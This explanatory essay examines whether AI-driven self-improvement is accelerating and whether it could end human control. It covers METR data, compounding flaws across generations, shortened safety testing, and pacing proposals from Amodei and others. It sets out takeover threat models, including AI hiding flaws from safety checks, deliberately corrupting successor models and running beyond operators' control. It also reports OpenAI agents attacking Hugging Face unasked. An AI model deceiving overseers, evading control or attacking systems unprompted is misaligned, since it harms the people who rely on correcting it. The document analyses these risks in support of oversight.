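Because of this error, sceptics cannot conclude from AI's failures at long tasks that it must be contributing little, and believers cannot take a doubled pace as a sign that AI is close to replacing researchers, as it would have been in the forecast. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too optimistic about task length. Naam calculates that the scenario's tasks for late 2026 are more than 100 times as long as those AI can reliably complete at OpenAI and Google.

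Some forecasters have become much less cautious. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such extrapolations deserve some weight, since cautious forecasts have often been wrong. But they depend on the last tasks being as easy to automate as the first, and in OpenAI's data the hard tasks differ in kind from the easy ones.

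### A faster pace and a rising pace

METR's result is good evidence that AI contributes a lot to AI research. It is much weaker evidence that the process keeps speeding itself up, because a pace that doubles once looks the same at first as one that keeps doubling. The table measures progress by the number of years it would have taken at the old pace.

| Year | Pace after a single doubling | Total progress | Pace that doubles every year | Total progress |
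|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 30 |

Anthropic is at the end of the first row, where the two cases are identical. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 as new models came in is consistent with this, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

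A feedback loop can double the pace of progress without sustaining its own acceleration. Suppose outside inputs such as new chips raise algorithmic efficiency by 1 percent, and each gain lets AI add another half as large. The 1 percent brings another half percent, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. As long as the outside inputs keep growing at the same rate, progress settles at twice its old pace. But the loop has only half the strength needed to pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, and progress would eventually slow if the outside inputs stopped growing.

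By the same arithmetic, a loop at nine-tenths of the threshold would make the pace settle at ten times its old level, as fast as the compressed decade that worries Ord. Nobody can calculate the strength of Anthropic's loop from METR's figure of 1.9, because the pace may take years to settle and AI was improving throughout the period.

If the index is still rising at about twice the old rate after another year, the speed-up was probably a single step. If it is rising at four times the old rate while spending, staff and chips grow no faster than before, AI is probably speeding up its own development. Growth in those inputs has to be considered because they are increasing quickly too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly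 rate in early 2026.

A rise in the combined growth rate of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue does not necessarily mean that either company is growing faster. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined rate rose towards tenfold as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

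## Whether rapid self-improvement would end human control

Even if AI progress keeps speeding up at Anthropic and its rivals, people will not necessarily lose control of it. Faster research produces more capable systems sooner, but a highly capable system that does what its makers want is still under their control. The last step of the runaway argument needs three more premises:

1. The AI systems' aims differ from those of the people who built them.
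2. People do not notice this, or do not correct it, in time.
3. The systems can act on their aims in the world, even if people try to stop them.

All three premises could be true of an AI that improved slowly. Speed matters because it could make each of them more likely, and the chances multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has a 50 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that all three are true is then one in eight. If a runaway raised each chance to 80 percent, the total would rise to about one in two. This is also how people who disagree modestly about each premise can disagree widely about the conclusion.

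### Flaws that pass from one generation to the next

Rapid improvement does not in itself give an AI bad aims. But in a runaway each generation helps to train the next, so a flaw in one could spread to all later ones. This might happen by accident, for example if an AI that rewards the wrong behaviour grades its successor's practice tasks. Ord also warns that a single unaligned AI, meaning one whose aims differ from its makers', could deliberately corrupt every AI that came after it.

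Suppose each new generation has a 5 percent chance of acquiring a serious flaw, and every later generation inherits it. The chance that the current system is flawed is then 40 percent after 10 generations and 64 percent after 20. Twenty generations carry the same risk whether they take two years or forty, unless people use the extra time to make new flaws rarer or to repair old ones. If checks between generations removed an inherited flaw half the time, the chance that a system was flawed would level off just below 10 percent.

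The danger therefore depends on how much checking people can do before each system builds the next, and a runaway leaves less time for it. A successor may not inherit its predecessor's flaws, because a company can train it from scratch on different data. But if the old system chose that data and wrote the training code, the new one still depends on a system that people have reason to doubt.

### A three-month test in a fast takeoff

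Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI progress sped up tenfold, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. During a three-month safety test, AI would then advance as much as it would in about two and a half years at today's pace.

| Pace of progress | Progress during a three-month test, measured at the old pace | Length of a test that spans three months of old-pace progress |
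|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3 months | 13 weeks |
| Twice the old pace | 6 months | 6.5 weeks |
| A year's progress every five weeks | 2.6 years | 9 days |

METR's estimate puts Anthropic in the second row. In the third row, a company that keeps building during the test will get results for a system far less advanced than its newest one. A company that waits will get results it can use, but a rival that keeps building may meanwhile make as much progress as would have taken 2.6 years at the old pace. Waiting for the same test would therefore put a company much further behind its rivals than it does now.

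By the same arithmetic, faster progress would widen the gap between the leader and everyone else. A rival that trails by three months is now three months of progress behind, but at the fastest pace in the table it would be 2.6 years of progress behind. Ord thinks this would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Chan and colleagues add that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack first. A wide lead could also help, because a company far ahead has time for a three-month test, but only if it knows how far ahead it is and chooses to use its lead for caution.

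### Overseers who no longer do the work

People also need the skill to recognise a problem. Chan and colleagues say that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, and staff may lose their hands-on knowledge as AI takes over the research.

Research on human expertise gives a reason to take this seriously. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala reviews that research and stresses that to become experts, people need feedback on whether they were right as well as practice. Weather forecasters and chess masters get this feedback and perform well, but parole officers and stockbrokers generally perform badly however long they have done the job.

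A researcher who approves an AI's finished work may, like a parole officer, seldom learn which approvals were mistakes. In a fast takeoff the feedback would be even less useful. If a flaw took a year to appear, the company might have replaced the system many times by then, and researchers would be learning about a design nobody used any more. Companies could slow the resulting loss of skill by having staff regularly do some research without AI, though that work would take longer.

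### From ability to power

An AI that is excellent at designing AI would not necessarily have power outside a data centre. Chan and colleagues accept that slow experiments, supply chains and regulation could hold back even an AI that surpassed people at everything. AI could also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it was superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

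Sotala examines how quickly a superintelligence could overcome such limits, and begins by rejecting the idea that it could foresee every contingency, as masterminds in fiction do. For many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements, so no AI could work out a complete plan for conquering the world in advance. But it may not need one. In most games, an expert cannot calculate a winning strategy from the first move either, but still beats a novice by responding better as the game develops. An AI that learned and reacted faster than its human opponents could have the same advantage.

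An AI would not necessarily have to learn slowly from experience. Sotala suggests that it could master software security and mathematics largely from existing material, and learn much about human behaviour from the vast online record of it. Physics would probably require new experiments, but the AI could start with the fields it could learn quickly.

How long this would take depends on how fast better algorithms and hardware arrive. It could be very fast if passing the human level mostly meant running larger simulations, but would take longer if it required new ideas. Sotala concludes only that AI might develop significant real-world capabilities "in a relatively brief time", and that nobody can rule this out. This conclusion answers the claim that research ability could never bring power, but it does not show that power would follow within months. Sotala also notes that a world able to build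 such an AI would have many narrower AI systems, some of which could detect it and respond.

Whether those defences would keep up depends on the field. In computer security, Chan and colleagues expect both attack and defence to move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and distribute a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

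### Whether safety work could keep up

AI can also speed up the search for flaws. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working on their own, found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts had. A company with millions of automated researchers could assign many of them to safety. If all research sped up equally, the company would gain a year's worth of safety work in the same five weeks as a year's worth of new abilities.

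Ord doubts that the speed-up would be equal, because deliberation inside companies and society's efforts to understand and respond would probably speed up less. Suppose half of the 13-week test consists of experiments that AI can run ten times as fast, and the other half is people discussing what the results mean. The test would still take about seven weeks, enough time for roughly 1.4 years of progress at the old pace. That is much better than 2.6 years but still much worse than the present three months.

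Trust is also a problem. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved challenge. An AI doing safety research might share the flaw it is looking for, or have reasons to hide it. A company could check a new model with an older one it understands well, but the older model may miss what the more capable one is doing. Automated safety work therefore looks most promising where a computer can confirm the result, as with a security hole in a program, and least promising for judging whether an AI has the right aims, the issue in the first premise.

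### Whether people would stop the loop

Every round of self-improvement uses chips and electricity that people control. They can slow the process by withholding either one or by refusing to approve the next training run, and they have already done so on a small scale. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks because its agents had behaved in alarming ways. In September, the company's largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold while it prepared new safeguards.

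This is a strong objection to the idea that people would be helpless to stop a runaway, but people who are able to stop may not decide to. The investor Gene Munster, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026), describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on whatever the others do, even if all would prefer a general slowdown. He expects any slowdown to be small, comparing it to going from 200 miles an hour to 195.

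Outsiders might not know when to intervene, because AI companies use new systems internally before releasing them. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing. Switching off a data centre might eventually not be enough either, because a more capable system might keep running on computers that its operators do not control. The self-improvement loop is easiest to stop early in a takeoff, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

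### Losing control without an explosion

People could also lose control gradually, by relying on AI that never improves explosively. For example, a tax office might hand 15 percent of its remaining casework to AI every year because AI is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. After 15 years, people would handle about 9 percent of the cases. Managers would still have the authority to overrule the AI, but most of the staff who could judge its decisions would have left, and turning it off would stop tax collection. If companies, courts and armies all did the same, people might dislike the direction society was taking but be unable to reverse it.

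In this case people could lose control because the targets they give the AI are slightly wrong and the change is too hard to undo. The AI needs no hidden aims and does not have to defeat anyone. A slower pace helps less here than in a runaway. People may notice the problem years in advance, but an organisation that returned to human staff would fall behind those that did not. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it to keep people trained or to make rules that bind every competitor.

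Chan and colleagues raise a political version of this problem. Rulers have always needed many officials and soldiers to cooperate, but automating the main functions of the state could reduce the number they need. Most citizens would then lose control to the few people who command the AI, rather than to the AI itself.

### An explosion that stays under direction

AI might also make ten years of progress in one year while its systems did what their operators intended and people still chose the goals and could halt the work. The growth models don't rule this out, because their equations describe research effort and efficiency but not aims. Keeping control would be easier if the acceleration stayed within a few technical fields, or if companies had solved most of the safety problems before it began.

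Even if one company's executives or one government perfectly controlled an intelligence explosion, almost everyone else could be left with no say. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one is vastly better than everyone else at thinking and carrying out plans. Spreading the technology widely would help preserve those checks, but it would also put dangerous systems in more hands.

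### Proposals to monitor the loop

Governments cannot respond to an acceleration that they cannot see. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover the AI that companies use in their own research or do not specify what companies must report. They suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports on:

- how far computing power, data, human work and slow processes such as training runs are holding progress back
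- what share of research contributions comes from AI, and how quickly algorithmic efficiency is improving
- who decides to give AI a larger role in research, how people supervise it, and what has gone wrong

AI companies could report, among other things, how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI, which economists need to know to estimate the returns to research. Independent auditors or government inspectors could also work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear plants and banks.

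Chan and colleagues list ways to slow the loop: limits on how much AI's abilities may increase within a given period, tools for verifying agreements, and procedures for pausing particular research workloads in data centres. Ord mentions compulsory pauses at set levels of ability and bans on certain approaches to self-improvement. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly designed rules to hold back every company except the one it favours.

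### The call to pace the frontier

The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in late July 2026 asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was one of them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models' abilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with equally bad aims could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

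Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two of safety work with today's models, before AI reaches critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work permanently inside each leading company, with offices, access badges and company laptops, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace. Third, governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to the first step. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also agreed that the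 pace should slow. Sam Altman wrote that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'", according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*.

At the end of September, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

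### Fourteen days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published two months after his first essay, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, evaluators inside companies, and slower development at the frontier. The laws would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejects a complete pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would let authoritarian states build the technology first, and would sacrifice great benefits.

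As a first step, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer.

Critics who want a halt consider Amodei's offer almost worthless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing to 85. Häggström supposes that AI would need six more generations to go from the start of full self-improvement to a critical level, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total.

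However, a fixed wait slows the loop proportionally more as the loop speeds up. Fourteen days lengthens a three-month generation by only about 15 percent, but it would double a two-week generation. If a company applied the rule to every new model, no round of the loop that used a new model could take less than 14 days. By Ord's theorem, growth through such rounds could not become infinite in a finite time. The present rule is much weaker, because Anthropic can keep doing research with its older models during the wait, it calls the rule an experiment, and its competitors have no obligation to follow it.

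### The case against slowing down

Some opponents deny the danger. Trump called the idea that AI could destroy the world a "hoax" about two weeks before signing the accord. He also says the United States must not give up its lead over China. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, supported him. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes Huang telling the industry to "run as fast as you can," the opposite of Amodei's advice.

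Others suspect the companies' motives. The investor Michael Burry argues that a slowdown would protect the leaders from competitors who are catching up. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, says OpenAI and Anthropic also face lawsuits if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, so making their models more reliable is good business. In The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, Sacks tells the two companies to slow down without first demanding special regulation, because they are the frontier.

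The companies' self-interest is a good reason to check their claims, but it does not make the claims false. Sacks is right that a company can slow down without a law requiring it, and OpenAI's pause is an example. A joint slowdown is harder because an agreement between competitors could break antitrust law. Amodei asked for waivers for this reason, though Altman thinks companies can begin without them.

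Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supports independent evaluation but opposes limits that the leading companies negotiate among themselves, since "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective". Rules that outsiders wrote and enforced would meet much of his objection. George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, argues that models capable of dangerous behaviour are already available, so slowing work on more advanced ones would not remove the threat. He is right about today's attacks, but that is no reason to hurry towards systems that could do far more harm.

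China is the hardest problem for supporters of a slowdown. Sacks thinks it very unlikely to join a global agreement, and the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China calls the campaign a "Cold War tactic". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants talks with China but would also keep advanced chips from it so that it does not overtake the United States during a slowdown. Restricting chips might allow more time for safety work, but it also gives China a reason to doubt that safety is the purpose.

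Delay would also lead to more deaths if AI is about to cure diseases. Amodei, whose father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still wants to slow down because he thinks a large reduction in the risk of catastrophe justifies a year or two of delay. Someone who considers that risk very small could agree with him about the benefits and oppose a delay.
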